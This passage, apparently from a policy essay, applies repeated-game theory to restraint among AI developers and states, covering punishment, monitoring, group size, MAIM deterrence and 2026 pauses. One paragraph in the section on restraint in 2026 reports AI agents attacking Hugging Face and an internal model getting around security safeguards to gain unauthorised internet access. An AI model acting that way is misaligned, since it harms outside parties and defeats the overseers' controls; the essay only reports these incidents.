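Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring *full dimensionality*, which means that each player's payoff can vary independently of all the others'. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have *equivalent* payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical once one player's are rescaled. Three firms that always divide a fixed market fail full dimensionality because any two shares determine the third, but they meet the weaker condition because no two firms always gain and lose together.

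Pairs matter because an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. The other players must deter a cheater, then deter any single punisher that refuses to do its part. Suppose the cheater and the punisher are two laboratories with one owner and identical interests. Carrying out any threat strong enough to make the second laboratory punish the first would hurt the first just as much, so the group would already have used that threat against the first.

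The condition is often necessary too, but not in every game. Abreu and colleagues note that the folk theorem may hold without it in symmetric games where the players can hold everyone to the minmax payoff at once. The linear game is one of these, since every developer gets 0 when all of them race.

The threshold game is close to the three-player example. If one player can race without causing the disaster, universal restraint gives everyone 0 and a lone racer gets 1. The others can push the racer below 0 only by causing the disaster, which harms them as much as it harms the racer. The theorem still applies because a lone racer does better than the rest, so the players' payoffs are not equivalent.

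### Making punishers willing to punish

Older proofs of the folk theorem threatened anyone who refused to punish with a longer punishment, and anyone who refused to carry that out with a longer one still. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail once players discount the future. In their example, an agreement gives each player a small amount a round, say 0.1, and a breach gains 1. Punishing holds the cheater to 0, but the punisher loses 2 a round. Cancelling the cheater's gain takes about 10 rounds of punishment, making the punisher carry them out takes a threat of about 200 rounds, and enforcing that threat takes one of more than 4,000. If the discount factor δ is 0.99, the 200-round threat already fails, because losing 0.1 in every future round lowers a player's discounted payoff by only 10, while ten rounds of punishing lower it by about 19.

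Two players can punish each other at the same time, and if either refuses, the punishment starts over. With three or more, there may be no way to hold every player to its minmax payoff at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward players for punishing. The other players hold the cheater to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds. After that, every punisher permanently receives a small bonus and the cheater does not. Anyone who departs from this plan is punished next.

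The bonus can be essential. Suppose each player gets 1 a round in peace, and punishing means three rounds of sanctions in which each punisher gets −1 a round. A punisher that refuses gets 0 in that round and 0 in each of the next three, when it is the new target. A loyal punisher gets −1 three times and then 1, a total of −2. Both get 1 from the fifth round on, so refusing is better however patient the punisher is. If loyal punishers instead get 1.1 in every round after the sanctions, the extra 0.1 makes up the difference after about twenty rounds, and punishing is better if the discount factor δ is above about 0.96. For AI developers, the bonus might be a larger share of the computing power allowed under the agreement, taken from the developer that broke it.

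### Why not forgive the cheater?

After a breach in the linear game with *r* = 2, grim trigger gives everyone 0 for good, while starting again would give everyone 1 a round. All the developers, including those that were cheated, would gain by agreeing to forget the breach. The threat does not deter a developer that expects this. The folk theorem leaves out this problem because it covers only players who deviate alone, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. The coalition tests showed the same weakness in a threat by nine developers to race if a tenth does.

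A punishment survives this objection if the punishers would rather carry it out than skip it. With two developers and *r* = 1.5, for example, the punishment can be that the cheater holds back for one round while the other races. The other developer gets 0.75 in that round instead of 0.5, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheater accepts this if δ is at least 1/3, the same minimum as for grim trigger.

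This solution gets harder to use as the group grows. Each punisher gets *r*/*n* while the cheater atones alone, and would get *r* − 1 if everyone held back again. The punishers prefer atonement to forgiveness only if *r* is less than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 with two developers, 1.5 with three and 1.11 with ten. With ten developers and *r* = 2, each punisher would get 0.2 a round from the cheater's atonement and 1 from forgiving it. A fine paid to the other developers avoids the problem, because they gain by collecting it and nobody has to race. The deposit that made a one-round agreement hold would therefore also strengthen a repeated one.

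### Cooperation by group size in the laboratory

Two recent experiments separate the effect of group size from the effect of the required δ. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) had students at the University of Pittsburgh play 20 repeated games, each with a 75 percent chance of continuing after every round. A round paid each member $20 if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. Depending on the version, a member earned either $9 or $1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others did, and one defector was enough to reduce everyone else's pay. Grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5 in the $9 version and 0.1 in the $1 version, so with δ at 0.75 cooperation was possible in both. The rates below come from the last five games, when the players had experience.

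| Group size | Cost of cooperating | Trust needed in each other player | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

The trust column comes from a theory of *strategic uncertainty*, meaning doubt about which equilibrium the others are playing. Suppose each other player uses grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Cooperating brings a long-run gain only if all *n* − 1 of them use grim trigger, which has probability *p*^(*n* − 1). A player should cooperate only if that probability is high enough for the expected gain to outweigh the first-round loss from cooperating. Adding players leaves the required δ unchanged in this design but raises the *p* a cautious player needs in order to cooperate.

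The theory predicted later rounds well, as cooperation rates there were similar in the two versions that need 33 percent trust. It predicted first rounds less well, because people were much more willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1. Early cooperation did not last in large groups, and in the last five games no group of ten had even one round in which everybody cooperated.

The same reasoning gives a condition for the linear game. A developer should start by holding back if

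*p*^(*n* − 1) ≥ (1 − *r*/*n*)(1 − δ) / (δ(*r* − 1))

With *r* = 2 and δ = 0.9, each rival must be at least 19 percent likely to use grim trigger if there are three developers, 51 percent if there are five and 76 percent if there are ten. All three groups are far more patient than the first table requires, so developers are likely to stop trusting each other enough to hold back well before they become too impatient to do so.

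Boczoń and colleagues also changed the size of the group halfway through a session. When pairs became groups of four at the $9 cost, first-round cooperation initially stayed high but fell to 17 percent by the last game. When groups of four became pairs, it immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent. In another version, a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. People cooperated less than in pairs, apparently because nobody knew which two should cooperate. An AI agreement that tolerates a few racers might have the same problem.

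Talking made the largest difference. When groups of four could exchange messages before a game at the $9 cost, 95 percent cooperated in the first round and 80 percent in later ones. Cooperation was already an equilibrium, so players only needed to know that the others would choose it. The effect disappeared when the chance of continuing fell to 50 percent, the lowest at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Because the messages came before play, the experiment does not show whether groups would have agreed not to punish a cheater if they could have talked during the game.

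Martínez-Martínez and Normann had 142 people in Düsseldorf play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average. The payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection, and cooperating or defecting alone were the same at every group size, so sustaining cooperation required the same δ. When players could only cooperate or defect, they cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs, and the rate fell steadily with group size to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but larger groups did not and seldom reached full cooperation.

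The direction of the group-size effect fits strategic uncertainty better than its magnitude does. The computer recorded choices every tenth of a second. If each tenth counts as a round, a player in a group of four needs only 12 percent trust in each of the others under the basic payoffs, and one in a group of nine needs 45 percent. If people take about three seconds to react, the figures become 37 and 69 percent, which fits the observed behavior better. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann doubled the gain from defecting alone, people cooperated less, and group size no longer had a statistically significant effect.

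In a second version, people could set a slider anywhere between full cooperation and full defection. They cooperated much less than people with only two options, because although the slider let them build trust in small steps, too few would raise their level first and wait for others to follow. This is evidence against the hope that developers will find a partial slowdown easier to agree on than a complete one, though a treaty with fixed steps would remove some of the uncertainty that the slider created.

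### A race that ends with a winner

The folk theorem assumes that the others can punish a cheater in later rounds. An uncertain ending is not a serious obstacle by itself. With ten developers and *r* = 2, grim trigger works even if the game has a 55 percent chance of ending after each round, as long as the developers do not discount the future for any other reason.

A known last round is much worse for restraint. In the linear game, restraint unravels backwards from that round, as it did in the truels with a fixed number of rounds. People often cooperate more than this argument implies, and Fudenberg and Maskin give a possible reason. If each player has a small chance of being a type that always keeps an agreement until someone else breaks it, restraint can be worthwhile for everyone until near the end. Their proof gives a number of remaining rounds that is sure to be enough. If each developer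 has a 10 percent chance of being this type and *r* = 2, that number is 167 with three developers and 2.6 billion with ten. Fewer rounds might be enough, but the reassurance clearly weakens as the group grows.

When a single round has more than one equilibrium, players can sustain restraint even if they know which round is the last, as Fudenberg and Maskin note, citing other work. In the assurance version, for example, the developers can all hold back in the last round if nobody has cheated and all race if somebody has. Both outcomes are equilibria of that round, so the threat to race is credible.

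Neither case covers a race in which the breach itself may end the game. Suppose that a developer that races alone has a chance *q* of winning outright before the others can respond, and that winning is worth *w* in every later round. If it doesn't win, everyone races and it gets 0 from then on. It holds back if

*r* − 1 ≥ (1 − δ) × *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* + δ*qw*

As δ approaches 1, this becomes *r* − 1 ≥ *qw*. With *r* = 2 and a prize of 5 a round, restraint fails if a single breach has more than a 20 percent chance of winning. With a prize of 50 a round, the limit is 2 percent. Greater patience doesn't raise these limits, because a patient developer gives more weight to a permanent victory as well as to a permanent punishment. Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids this problem because a firm that breaks a pause gains only a temporary lead.

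The limit also changes during the race. A breach might have a 1 percent chance of winning while the technology is far off and a 30 percent chance when it is close. If everyone can foresee the round in which the chance becomes too high, that round acts like a known last round, and in the linear game restraint can fail long before anyone is close to winning. A penalty imposed the moment a developer races, such as a forfeited deposit, does not depend on a later round. With three developers, *r* = 2, δ = 0.9, a prize of 5 a round and a 30 percent chance of winning, the penalty would have to be worth about 4.8 to deter racing, or nearly five rounds of mutual restraint.

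## How much monitoring restraint needs as players multiply

The folk theorem for three or more players assumes that everyone sees who raced. Developers enforcing a real agreement might have only a whistleblower's tip, an estimate of the industry's total computing use or a few inspection reports. Some breaches would be accidents, such as a training run that exceeds its limit because an engineer misconfigured it. Signals good enough to enforce restraint among three developers may be useless among fifty.

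### One alarm for everyone

Suppose developers play the linear game with *r* = 2 in every round, and a developer trying to hold back races by mistake 10 percent of the time. An alarm sounds if anyone races, and developers learn only whether it has sounded. Without mistakes, the alarm would be enough to sustain restraint in a group of any size, because every breach would set it off and the whole group could respond by racing. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) make this point about a similar game in *Repeated Games with Many Players*.

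If each developer has a 10% chance of breaching by mistake, one developer's breach affects whether the alarm sounds only if all the others comply, because any other breach would set it off anyway. The chance that all the others comply is 0.9ᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.81 with three developers, 0.39 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. False alarms also become more common as the number of developers grows.

With ten developers, deliberate racing gains a developer 0.72 in the current round and raises the chance of an alarm by 35 percentage points. Both figures allow for the 10 percent chance that it would have raced by mistake. To deter racing, an alarm must reduce each developer's payoff in later rounds by at least 0.72/0.35, or about 2.1. But the alarm sounds in 65 percent of rounds even when everyone tries to comply, so each developer would lose about 1.3 a round to false alarms. That is more than the 0.9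 a round that trying to hold back is worth over universal racing, so the group cannot impose such a punishment.

| Developers | Chance that all the others comply | Chance of a false alarm | Cost of false alarms to each, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 27% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 48% | 57% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 39% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 99.5% | 167 |

The alarm can support restraint among at most eight developers, however patient they are. If mistakes happen only 1 percent of the time, it can do so among fifty developers but not a hundred. Better safeguards against accidents therefore strengthen deterrence as much as better detection does.

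### How much the signals have to reveal

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure monitoring by its *channel capacity*, *C*, the most that one round's signals can reduce an observer's uncertainty about what the players did. A yes-or-no alarm has a capacity of at most one bit, however many players there are. The capacity of a market price or a noisy estimate of total computing use also does not grow with the number of players, *N*. The capacity of separate reports on every player, like eBay's seller ratings, grows in proportion to *N*.

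Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large. The argument has three steps:

1. If players make mistakes independently, what the signals reveal about each of them adds up to no more than *C*. The average player's share is therefore at most *C*/*N*.
2. If the signals reveal little about a player, a breach by that player hardly changes the probability of any signal.
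3. The group can punish a player only by reducing its future payoffs, and impatient players give those little weight. A slightly higher chance of a limited punishment does not outweigh the gain from racing.

When developers make mistakes independently, the limit tightens as the group grows. If they all used the same faulty software to measure their training runs, their mistakes would coincide, and the limit would no longer tighten.

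The result also concerns the average player, so a few players may still be tempted to cheat and yet hold back. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, one seller faces many buyers and only the seller gains by cheating, so monitoring the seller is enough however many buyers there are. If only three of the fifty signatories to an AI agreement have the computing power to race, the relevant *N* is closer to three.

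These results describe what happens as the group grows without bound, and they give no cut-off for ten developers. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a formula for the largest temptation that players can resist, but it is very loose for small groups. With ten developers, one alarm, a 10 percent error rate and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the formula gives a figure several times larger than the whole range of payoffs, so it rules nothing out.

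An older result gives a usable number in one case. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, borrow a measure of privacy from computer science. A signal is private in their sense if one person's conduct barely changes the probability of anything an observer might see. Privacy is good for patients in a medical database and bad for deterrence, because a cheat can hide as easily as a patient. If inspectors sample *k* of *n* players at random, no player can gain more than

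δ/(1 − δ) × *k*/*n*

by deviating in any round of an equilibrium, where 1 is the whole range of payoffs. If the gain from cheating is larger than this, restraint cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose δ is 0.9, inspectors check one developer a round and there is no other information. In the linear game with *r* = 2, the gain from racing is about a third of the range, so restraint is impossible with 28 or more developers. With fewer, the formula leaves the question open.

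Publishing several noisy statistics together may not help much. Pai and colleagues show that a noisy price combined with a noisy headcount is still a private signal in their sense. An AI agreement that relied on industry-wide totals would therefore get weaker with each new member, even if it published many such totals.

### Individual audits or group penalties

In a random audit, inspectors find out what one player actually did and publish it under that player's name. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that patient players can sustain cooperation if each is audited with probability *C*/*N* a round and (1 − δ)*N*(log *N*)/*C* is close to zero. This condition matches the one in their impossibility result to within a factor of log *N*, so no other kind of monitoring with the same capacity could do much better.

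Their proof describes how such a system might work. The game is divided into long blocks of rounds. Each player's score depends only on its own audits and determines how well it does in the next block. The score averages zero if the player complies. Occasionally, bad luck pushes a player's score outside the allowed range, and the group stops cooperating until the block ends. This is more likely with more players, which is where log *N* comes from.

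Group penalties do far worse in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider agreements in which everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war. Even if the players learn exactly how many of them cheated, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow roughly exponentially with *N*. The same holds if the players form two blocs and one bloc gains whenever the other loses. Penalties on all American or all Chinese developers would therefore count as group penalties.

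The linear game shows how large the difference is. Suppose first that developers learn how many of them raced but not which ones, and that they all race for good if the number is too high. A good limit has to be well above the number of mistakes they expect, which is two or more racers among ten developers and twenty or more among a hundred. Now suppose instead that inspectors audit developers at random. Anyone who raced pays a fine to the others, and everyone races for good only if it refuses to pay. With 10 percent mistakes and *r* = 2, restraint requires a discount factor of at least:

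| Developers | Group penalty, exact count known | Fines, one audit a round | Fines, a tenth of developers audited each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If a tenth of the developers are audited each round, the patience required for restraint hardly changes as the group grows. If there is only one audit a round, each developer's chance of being caught falls as the group grows, so the fine has to rise from 8 with ten developers to 98 with a hundred. Under the group penalty, the required patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), rises from about 7 to about 5,800 over the same range.

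With ten developers, the group penalty requires slightly less patience than the fines, although the limiting results might suggest otherwise. But mistakes would trigger the group penalty in 26 percent of rounds, so the agreement would last about four rounds on average. A mistaken fine only moves money between developers, and the agreement continues. An AI agreement with ten members should therefore prefer individual penalties mainly because it can continue after a mistake, while one with a hundred members could not work without them.

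Real groups seem to have reached the same conclusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales, and those who break its rules can face fines, legal action and even the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that fear of starting a price war motivates any producer to comply. The example shows that individual enforcement works on a large scale, but the federation can use the law to enforce its rules, which might not be possible for an international agreement on AI.

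### Punishment by strangers

Sometimes nobody keeps records, and the people a cheater meets later have to do the punishing. Economists call this community enforcement. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, recount how Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that it can work even among strangers. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whom they have met or what that person did before. They follow a *contagion strategy*:

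1. Everyone cooperates at first.
2. A player whose partner defects begins to defect against everyone.
3. That player's later partners begin to defect too, and so on through the population.
4. The first cheater eventually meets defectors almost everywhere and loses the benefits of cooperation.

The threat is credible only if a player who meets a defector does better by defecting than by cooperating to slow the collapse. Punishment also takes longer to reach the cheater in a larger population. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so it takes at least four rounds for defection to spread through ten players and at least ten rounds for a thousand. Players therefore need to be more patient in a larger population.

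Mistakes are a greater problem, because a player who defects by accident starts the same collapse. If each player makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, the first mistake comes after about ten rounds on average with ten players, and in the first or second round with a hundred. Cooperation then ends for everyone unless the players can start again. Ellison warned that a single "crazy" player who always defected could defeat contagion strategies, and that universal rationality is rather implausible in a large population.

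There is little laboratory evidence on large groups. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2026 paper, Camera and Casari (2009) and Duffy and Ochs (2009), among others, ran experiments on community enforcement with random partners and private observation. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) included a version with public monitoring and found that larger groups cooperated less. This result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations, including the doubts about what others will do that discouraged cooperation in groups of four and ten. A more informative experiment would test whether targeted sanctions work better than collective ones in large groups, as Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest.

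### Developers that never hold back

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a formal version of Ellison's warning in their work on "bad apples". They assume that each player has some chance of being a type that always defects, and that payoffs depend only on how many players take each action. Cooperation then fails in large populations even if everyone sees everything and is extremely patient.

If a rational developer races in every round, as a bad apple would, the others see what looks like one more bad apple. In a large group whose members cannot be sure how many bad apples to expect, nine, for example, are almost as likely as eight. The others therefore cannot respond very differently to nine than to eight, so a rational developer loses little by copying a bad apple. In equilibrium, then, bad apples can't earn much more than rational developers, or the rational ones would copy them. Since a racer in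 the linear game earns 1 more than a developer that holds back in the same round, rational developers must race most of the time.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound tightens as the group grows. Suppose that *r* = 2 and each developer is independently 10 percent likely to be a bad apple. Rational developers can then hold back at most about 54 percent of the time in a group of fifty, 39 percent in a group of a hundred and 13 percent in a group of a thousand. In a group of ten, the bound does not limit restraint.

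The argument depends on uncertainty about how many developers will never hold back. If everyone knows that exactly two of ten never will, the other eight can agree to race as soon as a third developer does. This is closer to the situation among a few well-known companies than among hundreds of obscure ones.

In *A Few Bad Apples*, the group cannot single anyone out. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, allow targeted rewards and punishments, and find that these help only if the group can push a defector's payoff below the population's average. Voluntary rewards for cooperators do not do this. Suppose nine of ten developers hold back and one races, with *r* = 2. The racer gets 1.8 and the average developer gets 0.9. If the nine pay one another rewards, they only move money among themselves, so the average does not rise and the racer still gets 1.8. Sanctions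 would lower the average a little too, so they would have to reduce the racer's payoff by more than 1 a round to bring it below the average.

In some games, players who know whom they are meeting can punish a defector by cooperating only with one another, so that the defector earns less than they do. This fails if cooperation also produces a large benefit for everyone, because the defector still gets its share. Safety from an AI catastrophe is such a benefit. Refusing to share research with a developer that races may not hurt it enough, so an agreement would need sanctions it cannot avoid, such as fines or limits on its chip supply.

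### A shared register or private observation

Developers may each learn different things about their rivals, for example from suppliers or former employees. An agreement could leave this information scattered or collect it in a register that all members can read. A register cannot make up for poor monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show that a player's gain from any deviation in equilibrium is at most

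√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff)

where *detectability* measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The limit is the same if the signals are private, if they are public, or if only a neutral mediator sees them and privately advises each player what to do. Members of an agreement who want to raise this limit have to collect more information, not just share what they have.

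Within that limit, sharing still matters, because developers can punish a cheater together only if they all know who it is. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) proves that patient players who see and talk to only their neighbours in a network can sustain any outcome covered by the folk theorem if the network is *2-connected*, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest connected. Renault and Tomala had earlier shown that the theorem can fail without this property. A ring of ten developers is 2-connected, but a star, in which nine developers communicate only through a tenth, is not, so the tenth could suppress reports of a breach.

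Each player in Benso's construction attaches a fresh random number to every message, and only its neighbours see that number directly. After a breach, the information spreads as follows:

1. The cheater's neighbours see the breach and pass on the cheater's name and the date.
2. A neighbour that catches a player lying sends out the number attached to the false message, as proof.
3. A player farther away believes a report only if it keeps arriving and no matching number arrives by another route.
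4. Once enough time has passed for everyone to know, all the players punish the cheater together and then reward those who punished.

In a 2-connected network there is always a second route for the proof, so a lone liar cannot frame anybody.

In a ring of ten, Benso's method allows up to 120 rounds for the news to reach everyone. A developer with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a punishment 120 rounds away only 30 percent of its full weight, and one with a factor of 0.95 gives it 0.2 percent. A faster method may exist, but a register that everyone can read would deliver the news in one round. If a single body kept the register, it would be like the centre of the star, so members would need a second, independent way to report breaches.

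Benso assumes that neighbours see one another's actions perfectly and that at most one player cheats or lies at a time. He leaves groups of liars for future work, but conjectures that protecting against them would require many more links. In a ring, two developers that are not neighbours could split the others into two groups and keep news from passing between the groups. An American and a Chinese agency could do the same if they were the only links between the two countries' developers and both preferred to hide a breach.

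## Applying the models to AI developers in 2026

To apply these models to AI, a forecaster needs to know how many developers are close enough to win, how far apart they are, and what each can do to the others. The answers depend on whether the players are companies or states.

### Who is racing and who can threaten whom

Among companies, Anthropic and OpenAI were the main rivals in late 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also build advanced models, and in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Allyn describes many others as trying to catch up.

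Among states, the United States leads in AI and China follows. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind in April 2025. That gap could matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because a short lead in time could then become a large lead in power. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with stolen American models. He adds that Russia cannot compete in AI as China can.

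The players also differ in the threats they can make:

| Who threatens | Whom | With what | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American or Chinese government | The other's AI projects | Cyberattacks, sabotage, missile strikes, blocking chip supplies | It could start a war |
| Russia | American or Chinese projects | Cyberattacks, sabotage, missile strikes | It could start a war |
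| A government | Developers in its own country | Fines, inspections, bans on releasing a model | It needs a law and the will to use it |
| A company | Another company | Racing in return, taking staff and customers | Racing in return adds to the danger for everyone |

A government's threats against its own companies are the easiest to carry out. In August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

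### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known theory of how states might use threats to deter each other from building superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that came close to building it, starting with covert disruption and escalating if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back.

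The main objection to the theory is that the threat lacks capability, in Zagare's sense. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals wreck it, so it might as well try. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

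Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 50. If sabotage only makes the project fail, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 98 percent of the time. If the racer also loses 10 when sabotage works, for example through attacks on other industries, a success rate of 82 percent is enough to deter racing. Abecassis accepts that broader punishment would strengthen the threat, but warns of a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

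Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend resources protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their harshest threats for the riskiest ones. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but the theory's original claim was stronger.

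A second dispute is about credibility. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and its threat would then fail for the same reason as the threats of classical deterrence theory. Delaney later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

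The critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because AI improves in small steps and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and argue that red lines can deter without being precise. Abecassis thinks a much faster recursion is plausible and would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

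Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion because he models a later moment, when the winner dominates so completely that the loser has no second strike and fear of retaliation cannot deter anyone. In reply to critics who compare MAIM with nuclear retaliation, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it relies on striking before a project succeeds. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to recognise a dangerous project and disrupt it in time, and if they can, Tan's objection fails.

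### Adding a third state

None of these writers presents a model with more than two players. Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States leads and China threatens it. Abecassis mentions that a third party might make the threats, but does not analyze that case. Delaney says that the logic applies to any pair of rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss Russia's incentives without modelling them.

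A multi-sovereign version of MAIM involves many states, but it describes institutions instead of working out what each state would choose. An international body would keep most advanced computing power in a few monitored sites, and a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch a site off. In an extreme case, states with the means could also attack a site.

Aambø's voting formula shows what such a low threshold would do. Suppose each of ten members votes for a shutdown 60 percent of the time after a real violation and 20 percent of the time after a false alarm. If three votes are enough, the group orders a shutdown after 99 percent of real violations but also after 32 percent of false alarms. If five votes are required, the figures are 83 and 3 percent. However, the low threshold makes it hard for members to protect a violator, because eight of the ten would have to refuse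 to act.

A third state also changes the original proposal. Suppose Russia shares China's fear of American dominance and decides independently whether to attack, with the same 60 percent chance. Delaney's estimate then rises from 25 to 35 percent. But if each state would rather leave the attack to the other, they are in a volunteer's dilemma. If attacking would do a state half as much harm as American dominance, a state that was the only possible attacker would certainly attack, but with two such states the mixed equilibrium leaves a 25 percent chance that neither does. A forecaster who adds Russia to the list of possible saboteurs therefore needs to know whether the uncertainty is about each state's willingness to attack at all or about which of them will do it.

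Delaying the leader may also help another rival instead of the attacker. If A is six months ahead of B and nine ahead of C, an attack by C that delays A by eight months puts B in the lead. To take the lead itself, C would have to attack both. China would have the same difficulty with the United States, where several companies are at a similar stage. If each attack has an 80 percent chance of working, three independent attacks on different companies have a 51 percent chance of all working, and ten have an 11 percent chance.

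### Restraint in 2026

Developers did hold back at times in 2026:

| Month | Developer | What it did | Prompted by an incident? | Conditional on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | No | Yes, it would pause only with a significant lead |
| August | OpenAI | Paused part of its training for two weeks | Yes | No |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | Yes | No |
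| September | Anthropic | Promised to admit outside evaluators | No | No |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No | No |

OpenAI's two pauses followed failures of its own systems. The August pause came after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The September delay came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Such an accident makes racing look more dangerous or more expensive to the developer that suffers it. The pauses therefore show that developers respond to the danger and expense of their own accidents, but not that they respond to threats.

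Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. The company moved the first stage of training from November to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

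Neither company attributed any of these decisions to a rival's threat. Threats may still have had an effect, because a developer that gave in to one would have reason to hide it. But a forecaster cannot cite the 2026 pauses as successes of deterrence.

The February policy is the clearest case of a promise that depends on rivals. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Such a promise gives rivals little reason to hold back, because it doesn't reward restraint and it lapses when a rival catches up. Under a promise to pause if the others did, like the Saudi and Kuwaiti offer to limit oil output, each rival's choice would affect whether the pause happened.

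In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI welcomed the essay. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. This promise is the closest the companies came to reciprocity, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping training.

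In November both companies proposed common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, because Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same report, adds that OpenAI researchers want the whole industry to agree on safety rules because cautious companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

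These arguments resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company wants everyone to be bound but will not stop alone for long. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei also calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example from the front also encourages others to race.

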